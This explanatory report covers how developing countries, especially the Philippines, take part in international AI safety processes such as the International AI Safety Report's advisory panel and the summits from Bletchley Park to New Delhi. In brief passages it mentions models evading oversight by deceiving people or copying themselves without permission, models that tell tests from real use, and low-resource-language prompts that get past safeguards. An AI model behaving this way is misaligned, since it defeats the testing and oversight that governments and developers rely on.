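# Developing countries in international AI safety processes: participation, local relevance and international alignment

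## What international AI safety processes are and which countries take part

International AI safety processes are the reports, summits, UN bodies and networks through which governments try to agree on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and sometimes on how to respond. Most began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A small group of rich countries started most of them, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in those countries and China. Other countries mostly use AI that foreign companies built, with safeguards those companies chose.

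A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering questions about medicine. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which largely explains why so few countries have one.

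"Safety" covers a good deal more in these processes than accidents. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and also loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
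- **Systemic risks:** wider social harm from mass use, chiefly to jobs and to people's ability to make their own decisions.

The World Internet Conference's experts group risks under five headings, but the risks are much the same. The experts consider crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing at present.

The safety report's choice of risks matters to poorer countries. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI and to complement the UN's work. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the same risk may look different from one country to another. They estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half the population in some countries.

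### Kinds of process

The main scientific report on the evidence about AI safety is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at the first AI summit requested in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Summits bring ministers, companies and researchers together for a few days and usually end in a declaration. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where participants issued the Bletchley Declaration. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

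The United Nations later set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that all member states may attend.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, links public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

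Regional organisations write guides for their own members. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, cite two from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): a framework of principles for AI governance and an expanded guide on generative AI, which produces text and images. They contrast this regional work with "club-based" processes, in which they include the summits. Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley Park summit, but Thailand and Vietnam did not attend.

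### What a state can do in them, and what binds it

Twenty-nine countries, including the Philippines, and three international organisations each nominated a representative to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. Panel members comment on a draft, and their role is "technical feedback only". The writers take up comments where they think it appropriate, so panel members have no veto over the report.

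A country can sign a text, such as a summit declaration. It can also vote, though in practice only at the UN, where every member of the General Assembly has one vote regardless of size. It can host a meeting, which gives it some say over the subject. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Britain had put other themes first in 2023.

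A country can also test AI systems if it has the staff and computing power. Singapore's institute joined the American and British institutes in the network's first joint test in November 2024. Few countries could do the same. Experts from the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

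Last, a state can write the results into its own laws, budgets and purchasing rules. This step can turn an international text into an obligation for a company or a ministry. But the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) notes that national rules stop at the border, and that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use their systems than most countries acting alone.

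Hardly any of the international texts on AI are binding. Most are soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that states are expected to follow but cannot be forced to. The advisory body found 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. Another 27 UN-related instruments, on other subjects, may also apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, but someone must first interpret how they apply to AI. The advisory body heard in its consultations that international monitoring, verification and enforcement would need treaties first, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. Until then, the main pressure on governments to keep their commitments is their reputation with other governments. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, an online catalogue of such texts, describes one class of them as "enforced by peer pressure".

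Few international AI safety processes are based on treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose membership extends beyond the European Union, has a convention on AI that countries outside Europe may join. In July 2026 a group of states founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, through an agreement that *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes as a treaty. A treaty binds its parties only to its terms, and Xinhua's account of the agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" but no duty to regulate AI in any particular way.

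### The count of 2024

In September 2024, the UN advisory body reported which of the 193 member states belonged to each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 24 countries belonged to three to six of the initiatives, 23 to two and 21 to one. The remaining 118 belonged to none.

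The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies (2023)
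- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

The 118 absentees were spread very unevenly over the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

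The results depend on the counting rules. A country counted as taking part in an initiative only if it had endorsed the text itself; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The count excluded regional initiatives, so a state that had worked only on a guide for its own region counted as taking part in none. It also excluded three UN texts: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The number of countries in all seven initiatives is partly an artefact, because one initiative was a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have belonged to it. The figure of 118 is more informative, since countries outside the groups of rich nations could have joined two or three of the initiatives. But it is based on endorsements alone, so a government that signed a finished declaration counts as much as the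 one that drafted it.

The advisory body was concerned about both fairness and the agenda. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release warning that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". The advisory body also listed subjects that matter a great deal in some regions but that the major initiatives had largely passed over, including access to computing power, training data, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict.

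The advisory body's survey was out of date within months, as the body had expected. New additions include the two UN bodies of 2026, which it had recommended, and the Shanghai organisation. If the Global Dialogue were included in a recount, hardly any state would be counted as taking part in no process, because every UN member may attend. That would reflect a real change in who attends, but it would not show who writes the texts.

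### Income classes

A developing country here is one that the World Bank classes as low, lower-middle or upper-middle income. These classes work better for counting developing countries than regional groups do, since the Asian group includes both Japan and Laos. Each year on 1 July, the bank sorts economies by gross national income per person in US dollars, after smoothing out short-term swings in exchange rates. The thresholds rise with inflation. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists them as up to $1,175 for low income, $1,176 to $4,635 for lower-middle, $4,636 to $14,375 for upper-middle, and anything above that for high income.

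The classes help decide which countries can get cheap loans and development aid. A country can change class because of revised statistics as well as economic growth. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes six countries that rose a class in July 2026. The Philippines moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income after five years of growth averaging 5.8%. Jordan made the same move mainly because its statisticians found that the economy was almost 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo left the lowest class chiefly because a census lowered its population count.

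A country's bargaining power over AI is separate from its income. Barbados is a high-income country with no frontier models and little leverage over those who build them, so it is a smaller state but not a developing one. China is still an upper-middle-income country, but it builds some of the world's strongest models. The Philippines is both a developing country and a smaller state.

### Three meanings of international alignment

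Governments often say that they want to align with others on AI, and they can mean three quite different things. (None of them is the technical problem of making an AI system do what people intend, which researchers also call alignment.)

The mildest form of international alignment is agreement on terms and tests. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out to "drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". It published its first common guidance in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define what a test is for, choose benchmarks, elicit a model's full capabilities, and record results so that other testers can compare them. Kenya is the only developing country in the network, but other developing countries can use its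 work too. Ee and Kraprayoon note that prompts in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards, and that developers have built a safety filter for Thai text. If Thai testers use the same methods as British ones, Thailand gives up very little and a foreign company will find it harder to dismiss their results.

Common legal rules require more from a country, which has to pass them and then pay for courts and regulators to apply them. Rules of this kind written by small groups have spread before. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the examples of the European Union's data protection law, which other countries imitated, and the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and G20 and now has the support of more than 130 countries. It also describes two failures, a multilateral agreement on investment and another on counterfeit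 goods, which both seem to have failed partly because the countries left out of the talks did not trust the result. A smaller state may well adopt rules from abroad and still have good reason to ask who wrote them and for what kind of administration.

The third meaning of international alignment is siding with a great power. The United States leads Pax Silica, a pact of more than 20 countries on the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. China leads the Shanghai organisation, whose 29 founders included Brazil, Russia and ten African states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A month later it had 38 members. The United States was then drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*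 (2026).

Indonesia shows why a government might refuse such a choice. It is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation and also nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is partly based in the British government's AI Security Institute. Indonesia can get evidence from the report and cooperation from the Shanghai organisation, and would lose something if it had to drop either. Ee and Kraprayoon describe much of Southeast Asia as performing a "delicate balancing act" between the United States and China. The region is also a frequent target of Chinese cyber espionage.

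The Philippines has aligned itself more closely with the United States by joining Pax Silica. CNA's *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can benefit the Philippines* (2026) describes the initiative as non-binding but also an attempt to counter China's dominance in AI. Philippine officials and industry leaders see it as a major investment. Others disagree, and in November 2026 protesters gathered near the American embassy in Manila before a visit by President Trump. *How Trump's Pax Silica AI Hub Deal Could Impact Indigenous Peoples* (Giella, 2026) quotes one group, GABRIELA, as accusing the United States of turning the country into "a militarized industrial enclave". A shared method for testing chatbots in Tagalog is unlikely to cause a similar dispute.

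## The Philippines on the panel of the International AI Safety Report

The Philippines has had an expert on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report since the interim edition of May 2024, apart from a gap in 2025. The panel's published rules allow a comparison between what its members may do and what Philippine officials have said about the role.

### How the report is made

The UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes how the work began after 30 nations agreed on it at Bletchley Park. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and placed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The participating countries agreed that Britain would keep the secretariat until they settled on a suitable international home. In February 2026 the secretariat was still at the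 British institute, where nine of its staff worked, while five others worked at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

The report's interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, published in February 2026, had more than 100. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025.

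A much smaller group writes the text. The 2026 edition has 33 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. They review existing research and run no experiments of their own. Bengio appoints the writers, with advice from the secretariat, and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

### What a panel member can do

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures, including the powers of the Expert Advisory Panel. The process runs as follows:

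1. Each nation that was present at Bletchley Park nominates one person, and so does the UN.
2. The panel meets at least twice during work on an edition. Bengio chairs the meetings, and members comment on drafts.
3. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates changes to the text.
4. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides.
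5. Members receive a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A Philippine member might think a draft overrates chatbot safeguards because the studies it relies on tested them only in English. The member can raise this at a meeting and send the secretariat a study of the same safeguards in Tagalog. If the writers disagree, Bengio decides, and the member can ask for a footnote. The member cannot insist on a new paragraph or delay publication.

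The panel is also only one of several groups that review the report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists. The panel then reviewed a combined draft, as did the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the 2024 rules, only panel members, including government nominees, can have a dissent recorded. They seem to have made little use of this option. The interim edition's "Differing views" section is one page long, and neither full edition has a section with that title.

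The 2024 rules may no longer apply in full. The British government wrote them for the first report only and said they should be reviewed before any later one. When it last updated its page on the panel, in July 2025, it changed only the list of members.

The description of the panel's job has narrowed. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked the members for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for comments on the full draft. By October 2025, the first of the two updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), mentioned "technical feedback only", as does the 2026 edition. This may reflect a change of wording more than of practice. The sentence after that phrase states that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy, which protects governments from seeming to have agreed to one. Influence over scope matters more to a developing country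 than influence over details, because the scope determines which harms the writers examine.

When the UK government launched the panel, it said that practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped inspire the rules. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so even a small state can refuse to approve a sentence, but no government approves the AI report. This makes the report faster to produce and harder for a great power to weaken, but it also leaves smaller states with nothing to bargain with.

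The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of 4 July 2025, which lists the panel, says that members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", a job that the 2024 rules do not mention. For a country with few specialists, this may be more useful than the member's input to the report, since a member who has followed the drafts can brief ministries on them. The secretariat had the summary of the January 2025 edition translated only into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages besides English. Filipino officials can work in English, but anyone who wants to explain the findings in Tagalog or Cebuano has to translate them first.

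### Who has held the Philippine seat

Dominic Vincent Ligot was the Philippine member of the panel for the interim and January 2025 editions. The Philippine Star's *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* describes him as a data analyst, software developer and founder of CirroLytix, an AI company. He also co-founded Data Ethics PH, an online community concerned with privacy, security and discrimination by AI systems.

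Ligot's best-documented views are about the people who make AI policy. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's website (2025) quoted him when the first full edition came out. Batapa-Sigue was then an undersecretary at the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the ministry that had nominated Ligot. He asked governments to consider "positionality" when forming policy teams, meaning how people's backgrounds affect what they notice and take for granted. If nobody corrects for this, he argued, "we risk creating policies that reinforce existing inequalities". He also thought policymakers and scientists often misunderstand each other because policymakers start from principles and scientists from data and experiments. On regulation, he favoured soft rules for particular fields over one strict law for every industry, though he could see the appeal of such a law.

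Ligot was talking about policy teams, but his point about missing perspectives also applies to the report. Its writers have to decide which studies to trust and which harms deserve a section, and people who have never lived with a particular harm may not think to look for it. The report names its panel members but does not publish their comments, so it is hard to tell whether Ligot pressed this point with the writers or how much it influenced them.

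By 4 July 2025 the Philippines' seat was empty. The official list marks both the Philippines and Australia as "Awaiting nomination". Bronwyn Fox had represented Australia on the panel for the January 2025 edition, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Australia is a rich country that belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so an empty seat is weak evidence that a country is poor or uninterested in AI safety.

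The timing was unfortunate, though, because two advisers helped Bengio plan the 2026 edition between February and July 2025, and the Philippines had no member at the end of that period, and possibly for longer. That edition also dropped bias, a subject Ligot cared about. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but they don't say who took part. A Philippine member might have made no difference, since the scope was narrowed even though Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all had members on the July list.

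The next Philippine member was almost certainly Leandro Angelo Aguirre, although the 2026 edition lists its authors without their countries. It names 32 panel members, which matches the number of countries and organisations that nominated someone. Twenty-eight of them were on the July list. The other four are Aguirre, Jonathan Collas, Aoife McLysaght and Liming Zhu. The four places to fill were the two vacancies and the seats of France and Ireland, whose earlier members are no longer among the authors. A lawyer named Leandro Angelo Aguirre has served as a deputy commissioner at the Philippines' National Privacy Commission.

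If this is the same person, the seat passed from the founder of an AI company to an official of the country's privacy regulator. A regulator is probably better placed to apply the report's findings in the Philippines, though the 2026 edition no longer has a section on privacy.

### Who nominates and who writes

The report looks fairly global judging by its panel, but not by its list of writers. The table sorts both groups by World Bank income class as of February 2026, when the second full edition came out. It counts writers by the location of their institutions, which may differ from their country of origin.

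| Income class | Economies in the class | Countries that nominated a panel member | Writers, by institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 87 | 18 | 30 |
| Upper-middle | 54 | 6 | 1 |
| Lower-middle | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 25 | 1 | 0 |

Two further writers, Clare among them, are independent and have no institution to count.

Eleven of the 29 nominating countries are developing countries: six upper-middle-income (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine), four lower-middle-income (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines) and one low-income (Rwanda). The Philippines has since moved up an income group, which does not affect the total. Developing countries make up 38% of the panel's countries but about 60% of the economies that the World Bank classifies. Of the 31 writers with an institution, only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for one in a developing country. China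 builds its own frontier models, and no writer works for an institution in a smaller developing country.

The January 2025 edition had 28 writers besides the lead writer, and Ng was again the only one at an institution in a developing country. The senior advisers are slightly more mixed. Of the 24 for the 2026 edition, one works at a university in Brazil and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The outside reviewers are the most varied group and became more varied in 2026, with the African Centre for Technology Studies and the company Qhala from Kenya, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda, and Digital Futures Lab and the software industry association NASSCOM from India. None of the organisations on the list is Philippine.

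Developing countries are therefore best represented among the report's reviewers and worst among its writers. The gap has an innocent explanation, which is that Bengio needed people who already knew the research on frontier models, and most of them work near the companies that build such models or at universities that can afford to study them. But writers have more influence than reviewers, because they decide what each paragraph is about before reviewers can object to it.

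The official list of July 2025 includes Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Neither Warren nor the United States appears in the 2026 edition, which gives no reason. Bengio and colleagues still referred to 30 countries in the update of November 2025, so the United States may have left after that, unless the figure was out of date. Nine of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work at American universities. The United States therefore still has a large part in the report without a nominee, whereas the Philippines would have nobody among the people who make the report if it gave up its seat.

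Most developing countries do not face this question because they have no seat to give up. The right to nominate a member still depends on which countries Britain invited to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The 2024 rules say that membership "should be reevaluated after each AI Safety Summit", but the main addition since the interim edition has been the OECD, most of whose members are rich countries. In Southeast Asia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore can nominate a member, but Thailand and Vietnam cannot because they were not at the summit.

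### How much of the report is about countries like the Philippines

The interim edition had sections on bias and underrepresentation and on a "global AI divide". In a foreword, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit "the specific context of both developed and developing countries". The January 2025 edition covered both subjects again, with about eight pages on bias and four on the divide between countries in AI research and development. It also had a section on market concentration, which matters to any country that buys all its frontier AI from a few foreign companies.

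None of these subjects has a section in the narrower 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration to support the narrower scope and leave the wider subjects to others, including the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. This division of labour is sensible as long as the UN panel covers those subjects. The risk for developing countries is that officials will see the subjects in the "AI safety" report as the serious dangers and the rest as a matter of fairness that can wait.

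The 2026 edition lists uneven adoption among the main developments since the previous report, alongside the growth of leading AI systems to at least 700 million weekly users. If few people in a country use AI, researchers will find few cases of harm there, and a review of published research will contain little about it. Low figures for harm may therefore reflect low use or a lack of researchers rather than the safety of the systems.

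Neither full edition has a section on language. The 2026 glossary explains jailbreaking (writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards) but has no entry for low-resource languages, those with little digital text available for training and testing AI. This gap is surprising, since writing prompts in less common languages is one way to jailbreak a model. There is also no section on countries with little capacity to test AI, although there is a chapter on how societies can become more resilient. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, comes closer to the problem in his foreword, where he ties AI safety in "India and the Global South" to "institutional readiness".

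Some of the general findings may matter more to the Philippines than to the countries that produced most of the evidence. Labour is one subject the report kept when others were cut, and the Philippines has a large outsourcing industry, whose call centre and back-office work AI can partly do. The 2026 edition also finds that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, but that systematic data on how common and severe this is remain scarce. It reports that safety tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Most companies' safety measures are voluntary, so a country that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the existing tests and on companies keeping their commitments.

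The lack of data on scams also gives the Philippines an opportunity to contribute. The report reviews existing research, and the 2024 rules allow writers to cite high-quality work that has not been peer-reviewed. A careful Philippine study of AI-assisted fraud could therefore be included on its merits, whether or not the country had a panel member that year. A member who raises a national concern without evidence gives the writers nothing to cite. For a developing country, paying for such studies may well be a better investment than lobbying over drafts, though it is slower and more expensive than nominating a panel member.

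### What Philippine officials said about the seat

Philippine officials often described the seat as more powerful than it was. The Philippine Embassy in Seoul (2024), for example, called the Philippines one of 27 countries "that sit on the board of AI Safety". It presumably meant the advisory panel, which had nominees from 30 countries and had no governing power.

More detailed claims followed the January 2025 edition. SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecommunications trade magazine, reprinted a post from Batapa-Sigue's website. The post says that the DICT "played a key role in the report's development" through Ligot, and that the Philippine contribution focused on the effect of automation on jobs in developing economies, the research divide between rich and poor countries, and fake content.

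All three appear in the January 2025 edition, but they had also appeared in the interim edition eight months earlier. Ligot was already on the panel then, and Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the scope, so the claim could be partly true. But 29 other countries also had nominees, and several of them had the same reasons to care about jobs and the research divide. A report on AI risks would surely have covered fake content without the Philippines' help. A year later, the research divide no longer had its own section, which suggests that any influence the Philippines had did not last.

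The claims had grown by May 2025, when *Driving Global AI Cooperation* (2025), on Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's website, presented the DICT's part in the report as further proof of the country's "position at the forefront of AI governance". The seat was vacant two months later. After leaving the DICT, Batapa-Sigue reflected on the report, summits and regional work in an essay on the same website, writing that the country had "a seat at the table" and that its efforts ensured "that our local priorities are represented" in the international agenda.

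The first statement is true of the report. The second goes beyond what the panel's rules allow, since a member can propose a priority but only the chair can include it in the report. It is also hard to reconcile with the British government's assurance that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". If a Philippine ministry could secure its priorities, American and Chinese ministries could too, and the report would lose much of its value to the Philippines as an independent source.

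There were good reasons to emphasize the seat's importance. Officials who want a budget for AI policy have to show that the country counts abroad, and the publicity helped bring the findings to Filipino readers, which is part of a panel member's role. The Philippine Star's article on the 2025 edition mentioned Ligot's membership, then described deepfake pornography, voice fraud and blackmail. But a government that believes it has already secured its priorities has less reason to fill a vacancy quickly, or to fund research that its next nominee could present to the report's writers.

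## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits soon became much easier to join than the safety report's panel. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of states signing the main declaration rose from 28 to 89. The wording on the dangers of frontier models became more specific at the second summit, weakened at the third and had disappeared by the fourth. The lists of signatories give only weak support to the idea that the newcomers, many of them developing countries, caused this decline.

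### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government chose the guests for the first summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, and called them "leading AI nations", although most built no frontier models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined it a year later. Ten of the original 28 were developing countries: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine.

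*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mostly about risk. The signatories warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They give developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only encourage companies to be open about their plans and set no binding rules for them.

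The Bletchley Declaration devotes much less space to development. The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build up their AI capacity, but they offered no money and named no one to do the work. They also accepted that countries may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, which may be more useful to a smaller state. For example, a Philippine regulator could rank voice fraud above biological weapons and still be acting consistently with the declaration.

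A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as the leaders of ten rich countries and the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Philippines, which had signed the general warning, therefore had no part in the talks between governments and companies about testing the models.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit on the same two levels. According to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' session on 21 May brought together the same ten countries and the European Union as the testing session at Bletchley Park. They promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in later talks and attached a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science, which led to the network of AI safety institutes.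 Kenya, which also belongs to the network, did not take part in the leaders' session.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met the next day. *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names Ivan John Uy, then head of the country's ICT ministry, as the Philippine participant. Mexico and New Zealand joined the ministers' statement, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, did not.

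The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further on frontier risk than any other summit text. It describes how models could pose severe risks by giving real help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

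They also wrote more about developing countries than the Bletchley signatories had. They wanted joint research and training with those countries, and testing methods that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". A tester in Manila could quote that phrase when asking a foreign institute to include Tagalog. But the promise to promote outside evaluation covered only models "developed in our jurisdictions". Few of the 27 countries had any, so the promise required nothing specific of most of them, including the Philippines.

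### Paris, February 2025

The third summit, in Paris, produced a statement with more signatories and vaguer wording. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the South African research institute Research ICT Africa, reports that 61 countries supported the statement. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, the United States and Britain refused, and the Philippines does not appear to have signed.

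Safety had become one aim among many. In the statement, quoted by Reuters, the signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as sustainable for people and the planet.

Research ICT Africa credits the Paris statement with being the first to recognise that wider access to AI could narrow digital divides. This slightly overstates how new the idea was, since the Seoul ministers had also written about bridging those divides. The Paris summit attracted $400 million for Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative, and 91 initial partners for a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Eleven of those partners were governments, including those of India, Kenya and Morocco.

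### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host one of these summits, and participation was much broader than at the earlier ones. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 120 countries took part. The summit was also open to the general public. Davison's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026), written for the development news site Devex, reports that an estimated 50,000 people came to the main venue, many of them looking for work or funding.

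India also shifted the focus from danger to development. It built the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social inclusion, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The dangers of AI were at most a small part of one pillar, whereas the Bletchley Park text had been about danger and had given development only a sentence or two.

Published totals for the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration differ, partly because countries kept joining. The first official figure was 88 countries and international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had signed. Two of the 91 are organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and the other 89 are states.

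The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsements. About 40 are from developing countries, four times as many as at Bletchley Park, but their share rose only from 36% to about 45%. (Research ICT Africa gives shares of 75% for the Global South and 35% for the Global North, which add up to 110%, so they cannot both be right.) The list includes the Philippines, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar and Singapore, but not Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam. It includes only 12 of Africa's 54 states. Nigeria and Türkiye, which signed at Bletchley Park, are not on it.

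#### What the declaration commits anyone to

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". In the closest passage, a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories call it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better. They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which leaves the main work to companies.

There is far more on development. The signatories want cheaper access to computing and other AI resources, more open-source software, training for workers and officials, and systems that use less energy. Most of these aims come with a new initiative:

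- a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources
- a "Global AI Impact Commons", for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another
- a "Trusted AI Commons", which collects testing tools, benchmarks and good practice
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
- a platform for sharing ways to use AI for social inclusion
- principles and handbooks on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI

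The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages, and the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the initiatives. A government that signed and then did nothing would break no promise. Signing also brings little benefit, since the Trusted AI Commons is meant for "all" to use and adapt. Vietnam can use its tools without signing, and the Philippines could have done the same.

Leading AI companies made more specific promises by endorsing two voluntary commitments that India announced (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). They agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, which would help officials study the effects on jobs. They also agreed to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

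The language commitment may matter more to the Philippines than the declaration, because only the companies can change their models. But it is mainly about making the models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. A company could greatly improve its models' Tagalog answers without testing whether Tagalog prompts get past its safeguards. Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies improve the answers or test the safeguards.

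Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was "a good sign". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

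#### What India and other developing countries gained

India gained the most, at least in money. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Two Indian groups account for much of what companies announced. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Both periods are much longer than Vaishnaw's two years, so the figures are hard to compare with his. India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply pact, on the sidelines of the summit.

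Other developing countries gained a host that shared some of their concerns, but people disagree about how much this helped them. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison that the location mattered because people with time and money had dominated earlier standard-setting, which tended to exclude experts from the Global South. She saw in New Delhi a "third way" between unrestrained American innovation and European regulation, starting from what poorer countries need AI to do. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an intergovernmental body, welcomed the attention to local languages but said that no African country could secure the necessary computing, talent and funding alone.

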